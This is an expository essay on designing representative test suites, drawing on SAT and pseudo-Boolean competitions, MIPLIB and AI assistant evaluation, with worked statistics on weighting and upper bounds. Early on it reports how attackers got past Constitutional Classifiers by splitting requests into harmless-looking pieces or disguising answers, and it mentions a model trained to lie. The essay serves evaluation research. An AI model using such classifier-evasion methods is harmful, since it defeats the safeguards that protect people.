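If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about a million to find 100 examples. They could use a classifier to pick out likely ones, but the test set would then leave out the harmful exchanges that the classifier misses.

Reviewers may also disagree about what they find. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check their labels against fuller information, about 25% of the labels changed. Constructed examples do not remove this difficulty. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to lie and kept only the lies for which its written reasoning revealed its true belief. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the selection favoured it by excluding lies where the reasoning did not reveal the belief.

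Collecting real examples can also be dangerous, because a successful request for weapon instructions produces a usable answer. Sharma and colleagues gave their attackers questions on related topics whose answers would not themselves be hazardous.

Even a perfect sample of past attacks would not represent future ones, because attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them. After the first Constitutional Classifiers, attackers found ways to split a request into harmless-looking pieces or disguise the answer so that it seemed harmless by itself. Sampling more of the earlier traffic would have given little warning of these methods, because attackers had no reason to use them before the classifiers existed. Reweighting a test set to match the attacks in past traffic has the same weakness, because the defence changes how common each attack is.

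Recent traffic is a much better guide to false alarms than to missed attacks, because most harmless users are not trying to get past the classifier. For attacks, testers can measure how much effort a breach takes. By the attackers' own estimates, four universal jailbreaks of the previous system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These times depend on the attackers' skill and pay, and someone with more to gain than a bounty might keep trying for longer.

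## How to build a representative test suite

Horrocks, Patel-Schneider and Sebastiani (2000) set out what makes a good test set for modal solvers. The problems should cover a large part of the input space. They should be hard enough to challenge current solvers, but most runs should still finish in a reasonable time. Difficulty should rise in steps, so that testers can see how running times grow. Problems with "yes" and "no" answers should be about equally common and equally hard. Other researchers should be able to repeat the tests. The test set should also avoid redundant, trivial, artificial and needlessly large problems.

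One set cannot meet all of these criteria. Many of the problems people pose are easy, so a set that challenges the best solvers is not representative. A set with equal numbers of each answer can also be unrealistic, since the answer to most subsumption tests in an ontology is "no". Researchers need the problems to repeat a test, but once the problems are public, they can end up in the training data of language models. A set with one problem of every kind covers the input space but does not match the mix of problems that any user has.

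Which criteria should take priority depends on what the tester wants to conclude, so the work starts there:

1. State the conclusion that the results have to support.
2. Define the target population.
3. Obtain a sampling frame, which is a list or log of instances to draw from.
4. Draw a sample.
5. Weight the results to match the target population.
6. Check them against actual use.
7. Renew the suite as use changes.

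### From a conclusion to a sampling frame

The claim "Solver X will load our hospital's ontologies in under a minute on our server" is specific enough to determine which instances to collect, which time limit to set and which machine to use, whereas "Solver X is the best" is too vague to test.

The results of the 2020 SAT Competition, a yearly contest for satisfiability solvers, show how much a vague conclusion can hide. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) breaks down the main results by the kind of problem each formula encodes. The table gives the three winners' places among 48 solvers.

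| Formulas about | Kissat-sat (1st overall) | Relaxed-newTech (2nd) | CMS-ccnr-lsids (3rd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 4th | 6th | 10th |
| Graph colouring | 2nd | 11th | 13th |
| Timetables | 41st | 21st | 19th |
| Anti-bandwidth | 26th | 2nd | 1st |

Anti-bandwidth problems ask for a numbering of a network's points in which neighbours get distant numbers. A school that chose the contest's overall winner for its timetables might have picked one of the slowest solvers for that task. But the timetable result rests on 14 formulas from a single author, so the choice might also have been fine.

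Testers should specify what counts as one instance when they define the target population. Suppose one customer sends 900 requests a day and 100 others send one each. An assistant fails on 10% of the big customer's requests and on 1% of everyone else's. Its failure rate is 9.1% across all requests, but the average of the customers' individual failure rates is 1.1%. Both figures are correct, so the tester has to decide in advance which one the conclusion is about.

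The sampling frame is nearly always narrower than the target. MIPLIB, a library of test problems for optimisation software, got some of its instances from the logs of NEOS, a free online solving service. These are mixed-integer programs, which ask for the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of linear constraints when some quantities, such as the number of lorries, must be whole numbers. Gleixner, Hendel and Gamrath (2021), in *MIPLIB 2017*, describe how the contributors reduced more than a million problems from 2014 to 2016 to 710:

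1. They kept the 14,571 problems that users had written in a particular modelling language and that took more than five minutes to solve.
2. They removed problems of extreme size and probable duplicates, which left 6,531.
3. They sorted these into up to 64 groups by size, by the kinds of variables, and by how far the solution changes when quantities no longer have to be whole numbers.
4. They took every problem from groups of one or two, about half from groups of three to ten, and about a tenth from larger groups.

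The last step samples unevenly, but the tester can correct for this by weighting each problem by the number it represents, which is about ten for a problem from a large group and one for a problem from a tiny group. Nothing can correct for the first step, which kept under 1.5% of the problems. That choice is sensible for developers who want to speed up slow cases, but it would be a poor way to find out how long NEOS users usually wait.

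### Sampling and weights

In uniform sampling, every instance in the frame has the same chance of being selected. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the frame into categories and decides how many instances to draw from each.

Suppose an assistant solves 90% of common tasks and 40% of rare ones, and 95% of the tasks in use are common. A suite split evenly between the two gives a score of 65%. The score in use is

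0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%.

The tester can get the same answer from the evenly split suite by weighting the results. Common tasks make up 95% of use but 50% of the suite, so each common task gets a weight of 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. Each rare task gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1.

An uneven sample can be worth this extra step. The table compares three ways to divide 200 tests. Errors are standard errors in percentage points. About two-thirds of results fall within one standard error of the true value.

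| Design | Common / rare tasks | Error in overall score | Error in score on rare tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 190 / 10 | 2.3 | 15 |
| Stratified, same proportions as use | 190 / 10 | 2.2 | 15 |
| Stratified, evenly split | 100 / 100 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Splitting the tests evenly across task types makes the overall score slightly less precise and the score on rare tasks about three times as precise. Testers who only want the overall score should sample tasks in proportion to their use, while those who also want to know about rare tasks should test more of them and weight the results by how often each task occurs in use.

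A weighted score is accurate only if the weights match the proportions of tasks in use. If 90% of tasks are common rather than 95%, the score in use is 85%. The tested tasks in each category must also resemble those in use. In the Warsaw chatbot study, the search did worse on students' questions than on generated ones even after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic, so weighting the generated questions by topic would not have eliminated the difference.

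Weighting cannot correct for a category with no instances, because a category's weight is its share of use divided by its share of the suite, and here that would mean dividing by zero. Testers who reweight the other categories to add up to 100% assume, often without noticing, that the missing category would score the same as the rest.

Test builders can calculate how much the use that their suite misses might matter. If the suite covers 98% of use and the assistant scores 87.5% there, its overall score lies between 0.98 × 87.5% = 85.75%, if it fails on everything in the missing 2%, and 87.75%, if it gets everything right. That range may be narrow enough for a score, but the same gap makes an estimate of the rate of harmful behaviour useless. If the assistant misbehaves in 0.01% of the conversations that the suite covers and in all of the missing 2%, the overall rate is about 2%, which is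 200 times as high.

### When nothing goes wrong in the test

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent conversations and finds no misbehaviour. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Finding no cases in 100,000 conversations therefore rules out rates above about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million conversations. If the tester finds one case, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

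The bound applies only to the population the tester sampled, and its assumptions are easy to break. If the grader catches only half of the cases of misbehaviour, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If the 100,000 conversations come from 5,000 users with 20 each, and whether the model misbehaves depends entirely on the user, the test amounts to 5,000 independent trials and rules out only rates above 0.06%. A large sample can also include few conversations on a particular topic. If one conversation in 1,000 is about medication, the sample contains about 100 such conversations, and finding no misbehaviour in them rules out only rates above 3% for that topic.

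Stratified sampling helps if the tester knows where the problem can occur. Suppose a model can give a wrong dose only in conversations about medication, which make up one in a thousand of all conversations. Testing 3,000 of them without finding an error rules out rates above 0.1% within the topic, and so above one in a million overall. Uniform sampling would need three million conversations to show the same. This reduction depends on finding all the relevant conversations, including those where a question about a dose comes up midway through a request for a recipe.

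### How competitions choose formulas

Competition organisers face the same choices, but they want to compare solvers across many uses, so they have no single target population. Froleyks and colleagues put together the main set for 2020 in four steps:

1. Each team entering the main track had to submit 20 new formulas. With contributions from others, this gave 1,260 formulas from 27 authors.
2. The organisers removed every formula that MiniSat, by then an old solver, could solve in ten minutes. This left 1,012.
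3. From each author they drew up to seven satisfiable and seven unsatisfiable formulas at random, and filled any gaps with formulas whose answer nobody knew. They then removed eight of the 308 to reach 300.
4. They added 100 formulas from earlier competitions to even out the answers. The final set had 135 satisfiable formulas, 135 unsatisfiable ones and 130 with no known answer.

The limit of 14 formulas per author stops one contributor from dominating the suite. One author submitted 393 formulas about bit-vectors (binary numbers of fixed length) and another submitted 14 about graph colouring, and each got 14 places. Ignoring the number of submissions makes sense because it mostly reflects how easily someone can produce them. But the limit applies to authors, not subjects, so cryptography, which had three authors, got 34 places.

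Froleyks and colleagues came to regret balancing satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately for each author. This put authors who had submitted only one kind at a disadvantage, and the 300 new formulas still included 114 satisfiable ones and only 78 known to be unsatisfiable.

To test how much the random draw mattered, they removed formulas at random from the 316 that at least one solver had solved, and ranked the solvers again. The average rank correlation with the original order stayed above 0.99 until they had removed 95 formulas, and above 0.96 until they had removed 200. But with 48 solvers, a correlation of 0.99 still allows the winner to drop to 14th place while the 13 solvers behind it each move up one. Removing formulas also cannot reveal a bias that the whole collection shares. They acknowledged this, but thought the families together were representative because each came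 from a different area and often from current research. The problems in current research may not resemble those that people run solvers on every day.

Existing test suites may be biased towards problems that current tools can already solve. In *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues report on a seminar of competition organisers in October 2025. The panel on benchmarks said that existing sets often come from a few contributors, or from areas where current tools already do well, and that different mixes produce different rankings. Under the 2026 rules in SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, at least half of a team's 20 formulas must take MiniSat more than a minute but the team's own solver less than an hour. This rule keeps the contest informative, but it also favours problems that somebody can already solve over those that users have given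 up on.

The 2026 contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers deals with easy instances differently. These solvers handle weighted conditions such as 3A + 2B + C ≥ 4, in which a true variable counts as 1 and a false one as 0. According to CRIL's *Benchmarks selection*, the organisers counted an instance as easy if every solver in a small group finished it within 60 seconds. They chose solvers from the top and bottom of the previous year's results, so the definition depends less on any one program than a MiniSat test does. In the track for yes-or-no problems, 35.5% of the 20,906 available instances were easy. The organisers limited these to 20% of the selection instead of removing them all.

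If a test suite keeps some easy instances, weighting can restore the original proportions. For example, if 35.5% of the original instances were easy but only 20% of the selected ones are, each easy instance gets a weight of 35.5 / 20 ≈ 1.8 and each harder one gets a weight of 64.5 / 80 ≈ 0.8. Weighting cannot undo the SAT Competition's filter, because it removes all the formulas that MiniSat solves quickly.

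### Selection by features in MIPLIB 2017

A limit on problems per author works only if different authors submit different problems. For the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, Gleixner and colleagues started with 5,721 submissions and measured the similarity between them directly.

1. They simplified each instance in obvious ways and dropped 55 that this solved or turned into a much easier type of problem.
2. They calculated 105 features of each remaining instance, in 11 groups. The features include the number of variables, the share that must be whole numbers, and the range of the coefficients.
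3. Some contributors had submitted one model many times with different data, in one case 360 times. From each set of more than five such instances, they kept the five or ten that were furthest apart in their features. This left 2,182.
4. They sorted these into clusters 11 times, once for each group of features, and looked for the largest selection that drew fairly evenly on the clusters each time. They allowed at most five instances from any one model and required at least one from every contributor. The result was a collection of 1,065.
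5. From the collection they chose 240 instances for comparing solvers. At least one of eight solvers had to finish each instance within four hours, and at least half of the solvers had to need ten seconds or more.

Choosing the largest balanced selection is itself a mixed-integer program, which they gave to a solver. The result depended on how much imbalance they allowed. When the number of instances from a cluster could differ from its target by 30%, the largest selection had 740 instances. At 50%, the limit they used, it had 1,065. At 10%, no selection met all the conditions.

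Features do not capture everything that makes an instance hard. Two of the 240 instances come from the same model of container haulage. Seven of the eight solvers solved one of them, in a median time of 40 seconds, but only three solved the other within four hours. For the last step, Gleixner and colleagues therefore also sorted the instances by each solver's running times, so that no solver would look better or worse on the 240 than on the collection.

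MIPLIB's compilers deliberately ignored how often each kind of instance appeared among the submissions, and they warn that average performance on the 240 instances is the wrong basis for choosing a solver for a particular application. Each of the eight solvers was the fastest on at least one instance. In the terms of Horrocks, Patel-Schneider and Sebastiani, MIPLIB covers a large area of the input space. It is not a representative test set for any one company. A company could, however, pick out the instances that resemble its own and weight those.

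### Finding regions without tests

Instance space analysis is a way to look for kinds of instance missing from a collection such as MIPLIB, whose organisers could choose only from what people had sent them. Smith-Miles and Muñoz, in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, describe each instance by its features and place it on a two-dimensional map, where similar instances lie close together. Colouring the map by running time shows where each solver does well or badly, which an average hides. The method has spread well beyond solvers, and *instancespace* (2025), which presents a software package for it, mentions studies of autonomous driving and sports timetabling.

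A simple map could place satisfiability formulas by their modularity and their number of clauses per variable. Random 3-SAT formulas have low modularity and most industrial ones have high modularity, so a test set of only these two kinds would leave a gap in the middle. A tester could fill it with Community Attachment formulas of medium modularity and see where one solver starts to outperform another. Smith-Miles explained at the October 2025 seminar that she uses genetic algorithms when no generator exists for the missing instances. These algorithms repeatedly alter and combine existing instances and keep the ones that land closest to the gap.

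A region of the map may be empty because users never have such problems or because no instance can combine those features. Adding recent real instances to the map helps to identify faults in the test set, because a region that contains real instances but no tests is a gap that matters. The map also depends on which features are chosen. Modularity ignores negation, so a very hard formula and a trivial one could occupy the same point on the simple map above.

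### A suite from user requests

An AI assistant's logs are a much better sampling frame than most solver developers have, but filtering them can make the sample less representative. Li, Chiang and colleagues used five filters to select the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard-Auto from 200,000.

| Filter | Can weights undo it? |
|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | Yes, by counting each prompt as often as it occurred |
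| Keep only single-turn prompts in English | No |
| Keep only prompts that meet six of the seven criteria | No |
| Remove topics with a low average | No |
| Take two prompts from each of 250 random topics | Yes, by the size of each topic |

These filters suited the purpose, which was to tell strong models apart with few prompts. A company that wants to know how well its assistant serves its users could start from similar logs and proceed differently:

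1. Draw requests at random from a recent period, before any filtering, from users who have agreed to this.
2. Keep the conversation up to each request, because "make it shorter" means nothing alone.
3. Remove personal details. If some requests make no sense without them, drop those and record how many there were and of what kind.
4. Merge exact duplicates, but keep the count as a weight.
5. Label the requests by topic, language and difficulty, and draw extra ones from the categories that are rare but important.
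6. Send requests without a fixed right answer to human graders.

The last step, including requests that a program cannot score, is the most expensive and the most tempting to skip. In Warsaw, nearly half of the students' questions to the chatbot had no fixed answer page, so a suite limited to questions that a program can score would have left them out. If human grading costs too much, the company can grade a random tenth of these requests and give each graded request a weight of ten.

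### When real instances are unavailable

Real instances may be unavailable because they are private or secret, or because the task is too new to have any. Substitutes must then preserve the properties that matter to the conclusion the test is meant to support. Wang and colleagues were testing a cache, so they needed to keep only the pattern of repetition in Alibaba's requests. If they had been testing the quality of answers, they would have had to keep the requests' meaning and change only the names and numbers.

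Another option is to generate instances in the original problem domain and let the usual software translate them. For a special track in 2020, Froleyks and colleagues took tasks from planning competitions, in which a program must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Planning programs turn such a task into a series of formulas, each of which has a solution exactly when a plan of a given length exists. The hardest formula is usually the last one without a solution. These formulas have the structure that planning software produces. More than 98% of their clauses had two literals, compared with under 60% in the main track, and a generator designed without knowledge of planning would probably not have reproduced this.

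Even here, the demand for difficulty changed the mix of formulas. MiniSat solved many of them in under ten minutes, so the organisers replaced those with formulas from another translation, which allows only one action per step. Of the final 200 formulas, 131 used such a translation, though the planning program behind them normally uses one that allows several actions at once. The winner solved 80 formulas and the runner-up 79, so the usual translation might well have led to a different winner.

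Testers of language models can replace private conversations with public ones that users have agreed to share. WildChat was used this way in the forecasts of misbehaviour, but weighting its conversations cannot make up for the kinds of agentic task it lacks. Where live tools are too risky to connect, testers can use simulated ones after checking them by replaying past tasks.

A small set of real instances is far more useful for checking any substitute than for supplementing it. Adding 50 real formulas to 5,000 generated ones has almost no effect, but testing on those 50 separately can show whether settings that do well on the generated formulas also do well on real ones, which is what the Q-score measures.

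### Separate parts and a dated check

Since the criteria conflict, it is better to build a suite in parts than to compromise on all of them. A representative part estimates performance in use. A stress part contains hard, rare and adversarial instances, regardless of how often they occur in practice. A diagnostic part isolates single abilities or components, for example with pairs of puzzles that differ by one "not" or formulas of gradually increasing depth.

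A suite's average score depends on how many tests each part happens to have. Suppose a suite has 200 representative tests and 400 stress tests, and a new version of an assistant falls from 90% to 85% on the representative tests but rises from 30% to 50% on the stress tests. Its average rises from 50% to about 62%, although it now does worse on the representative tests. Reporting the two scores separately lets a developer decide whether the gain on stress tests is worth that loss.

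Some of each part of the test suite should stay hidden from developers. Malte Helmert, who spoke about the planning competitions at the October 2025 seminar, called a problem domain "burned" once it is public, because the main difficulty in planning is adapting to unseen domains. The SAT Competition uses mostly new formulas each year and publishes them afterwards, so that the tests are secret at first but the results can still be repeated.

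Hidden test instances become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody publishes them. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of an assistant on the same 200 hidden tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. If each score has a standard error of 2.3 points, luck alone will make the chosen version look up to about 4 points better than it is. The exaggeration is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same tasks, and testing the chosen version on fresh instances removes it.

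Organisers can unintentionally bias results if they choose the instances after seeing the solvers. SAT Competition (2026) published its selection script on 17 March, a month before the deadline for submitting formulas. CRIL published its script and the random seed, so anyone can repeat the selection.

A suite also becomes easier as systems improve. Gurobi, CPLEX and Xpress are three leading commercial solvers for mixed-integer programs. On the benchmark set of MIPLIB's 2010 edition, the average time of the fastest of the three on each instance fell from 36.3 to 13.5 seconds by December 2018, on the same hardware. Gleixner and colleagues give this progress as the reason for a new edition. Renewal is slow, however. MIPLIB invited submissions for the next edition until 30 November 2024, but in March 2026 its home page still offered the 240 instances from 2017.

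The way people use a system also changes, so every result from the representative part should be reported with the date it was last compared with actual use. Suppose the assistant from the earlier example scores 87.5% in the suite. In March, graders mark 400 random requests from that month and get 86%, which is within the sampling error. When they repeat this in September, they get 79%, a difference larger than the sampling error. The company should then find out what changed before it replaces any tests. If rare tasks have grown from 5% to 15% of use, reweighting the existing results gives 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 40% = 82.5%. The new mix explains 5 of the 8.5 missing points, and the suite needs only new weights to correct for it. The other 3.5 points may be chance, or they may come from a kind of request that did not exist when the company drew its sample, in which case the suite needs new instances.
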